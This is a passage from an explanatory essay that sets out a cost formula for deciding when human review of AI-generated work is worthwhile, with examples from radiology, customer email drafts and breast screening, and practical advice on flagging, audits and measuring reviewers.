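| Inexperienced | 20% | 20% | 51% |
| Moderately experienced | 25% | 19% | 43% |
| Very experienced | 46% | 18% | 28% |

At these rates, an inexperienced reader would improve on the suggestions only if more than half of them were wrong, even if the reader worked for nothing. The case for a final human check therefore depends heavily on who does the checking. But the experiment was small and used simulated suggestions, and the calculation treats every wrong category as equally bad, so the result isn't a reason for a hospital to dismiss its radiologists.

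The heart-sound experiment gives similar figures. In its last ten recordings every suggestion was wrong, so the participants' 58% accuracy is their repair rate. If they repaired mistakes at the same rate in the first ten, where 90% of the suggestions were correct and the participants were 81% accurate, they must have replaced about 16% of the correct suggestions with wrong answers. Even if review cost nothing, it would help only when *p* was above about 22%. That fits the results, since participants did worse than the system only when it was wrong 10% of the time.

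Reviewers of customer emails may spoil far fewer drafts than this, because a good email is easier to recognise than a faint heart murmur.

### Ask for missing facts early

If the model lacks a fact, a question before the first draft is usually much more worthwhile than a review afterwards. The person who knows the delivery threshold can supply it in a few seconds, and the answer is unlikely to spoil anything. Under the formula, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a wrong guess is above 1.1% (with *h* = 0.95, *s* = 0 and *c* = 2). A reviewer who sees only the finished work may not realise that the model guessed.

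The decision to ask has to account for the interruption, though, and a person who gets 20 questions an hour will start giving careless answers. It makes sense to collect the questions and ask them together where possible.

Some questions can't be asked until the work has started. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* compares work with AlphaEvolve to ordinary science, where many details of an experiment become clear only once it is under way. A sensible routine is to ask for the facts that are obviously missing, produce a small first version, and then ask what is wrong with it. Running 50 rounds before anyone checks the output is risky if the problem is still unclear.

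People also need to say what they want changed. Lee and colleagues report that about 10% of 159,134 real requests to ChatGPT asked for some kind of refinement. Adding a sentence such as "the second paragraph promises a refund we don't offer" to a request like that takes the user very little effort and could raise *h* a lot.

### Send people the doubtful cases

Reviewing everything and reviewing nothing can both be poor choices. Suppose the company has 1,000 drafts, a warning signal flags 200 of them, and 20% of the flagged drafts are wrong, compared with 3% of the rest. The average error rate is 6.4%, below the 8.3% threshold, so someone who looked only at the average would review nothing.

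| Policy | Reviews | Wrong replies sent | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 0 | 64 | 12,800 |
| Review everything | 1,000 | about 38 | 15,584 |
| Review the flagged drafts | 200 | about 39 | 9,440 |

Reviewing only the flagged drafts takes a fifth of the work of reviewing everything and leaves just one more wrong reply. In the other 800 reviews, reviewers fix about 17 errors and introduce about 16. Zhu and colleagues suggest a similar approach for future work on interview answers, in which a person steps in only for edge cases.

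All of this depends on the quality of the signal. A model's assessment of its own output is a poor signal, because models tend to rate their own work favorably. Better signals include a failed test, a disagreement between a doctor and a model that judged separately, and a risk score that someone has checked against outcomes. The breast-screening score was a good signal because, at the rates in the earlier section, cancers were about 90 times as common among the women with the top score as among the others.

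The company then has to turn the signal into an estimate of the probability *p*, because a warning can sound serious without showing how likely an error is. It could carefully check a few hundred old drafts and count how many of the flagged and unflagged ones were wrong.

A person isn't always needed when *p* is high. The software that Xu and colleagues used could swap the most suspect preference labels by itself, since each label has only one alternative. Most email drafts could be corrected in many ways, so knowing that a draft is wrong isn't enough to know which correction is right.

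Xu and colleagues also point out that labelling can reach full agreement with human preferences before the budget runs out. It may be time to stop when the pairs selected for human review no longer have clear features that separate the better answer from the worse. In a company's review process, the equivalent sign is that a flagged group's error rate has dropped below the threshold.

### Audit a random sample of what nobody reviewed

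If people see only the drafts that the routing system flags, they won't discover the bad ones it misses or notice when the unflagged drafts get worse. The company should therefore have someone check a random sample of the 800 drafts that skipped review.

If 3% of drafts are wrong, a careful auditor who checks a sample of 100 would expect to find about three wrong ones. The auditor would find eight or more only about 1% of the time, so that result would be a good reason to investigate. If the auditor finds none, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%.

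The audit has to be more careful than an ordinary review, because a reviewer with the rates in the example would want to change about four of the 100 drafts, and about half of those were already right. A second auditor, or access to the customer's full record, would help separate real errors from differences of opinion.

Small samples don't work when errors are as rare as missed cancers, which is why screening software needs regular tests on old mammograms instead.

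If the company shared the audit results, reviewers would also learn which drafts they had wrongly approved or changed, which is feedback that most experiments lacked. The company could test whether this feedback improves reviewers' judgement by giving it to a randomly chosen half of them, which would be a more direct test than anything in the 74 papers.

### Measure the reviewer too

The repair rate is easy to guess and fairly easy to measure. Someone can mix drafts with known errors into a reviewer's normal work, as OpenAI did when it tested people and CriticGPT on inserted bugs. If the reviewer repairs 35 of 50 errors, the estimate of *h* is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 56% to 81%. Over that range, the threshold in the example only varies from about 7% to 10%, so 50 planted errors may be enough.

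Estimating the spoiling rate takes a larger sample because the rate is usually lower. If the reviewer damages one good draft out of 50, the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 10%. At 10%, the threshold would be 17.5% instead of 8.3%. Several hundred good drafts would give a more useful estimate, and the company can collect them from ordinary reviews if it keeps both the original and the edited version.

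The planted errors should be about as rare and as subtle as the real ones, because a reviewer who finds an absurd mistake in every second draft will soon realize it is a test.

### What the rule leaves out

The formula treats every error as equally harmful, which is clearly wrong in medicine. A false alarm in breast screening leads to more tests, while a missed cancer can be fatal. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend measures that include the expected loss from each kind of error, since a person may be worth including just to prevent a few disasters, even if average accuracy falls. The formula can account for this by using a separate loss for each kind of error. If the loss is 200 for a missed error but only 20 for a spoiled draft, the threshold in the example falls from 8.3% to 6.0%.

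Even errors of the same kind can differ in severity. Among the cancers diagnosed between screenings in the Swedish trial, AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports 21% fewer large tumours with AI and 27% fewer of the subtypes other than luminal A, which tend to be more aggressive. If those differences are real, the simple count understates the benefit. But chance could easily explain the overall difference, and these come from even fewer cases.

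Accountability doesn't fit into the formula. A patient may want a doctor to answer for a diagnosis, and the law may require it, even if the doctor adds no accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation, the right comparison is between people with AI and people without it. That comparison shows a gain of 0.64 from adding AI, but they found signs that journals favour positive results of this kind, so the true gain is probably smaller.

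Holding someone responsible for a decision doesn't enable them to catch its errors. A reviewer with a low *h* and 60 seconds per case mostly serves to take the blame when the decision is wrong. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may need to share accountability with physicians.

Errors that resemble correct work are a harder problem, because they lower both the estimate of *p* and the reviewer's chance of noticing. An invented figure in a CV looks like a real one. A repair rate of 70% could mean that a reviewer has a 70% chance of catching any error, or that they always catch certain kinds of error, which make up 70% of the total, and never catch the rest. In the first case, a second reviewer with the same skill would cut the remaining errors from 30% to 9%. In the second, all 30% would remain, and the company would need a different kind of check, such as asking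 the candidate or comparing the figure with a record.

Both *p* and *h* can change over time. People who only review may lose the skill that made them useful, which lowers *h*, and a new model changes both values. Suppose an upgrade halves the error rate from 10% to 5%, but the remaining errors are so subtle that reviewers repair only 35% of them. Under the example's costs, review was worthwhile for the old model but isn't for the new one. Even without review, the new model would cost 10 per draft, compared with 17.6 for the old model with review.
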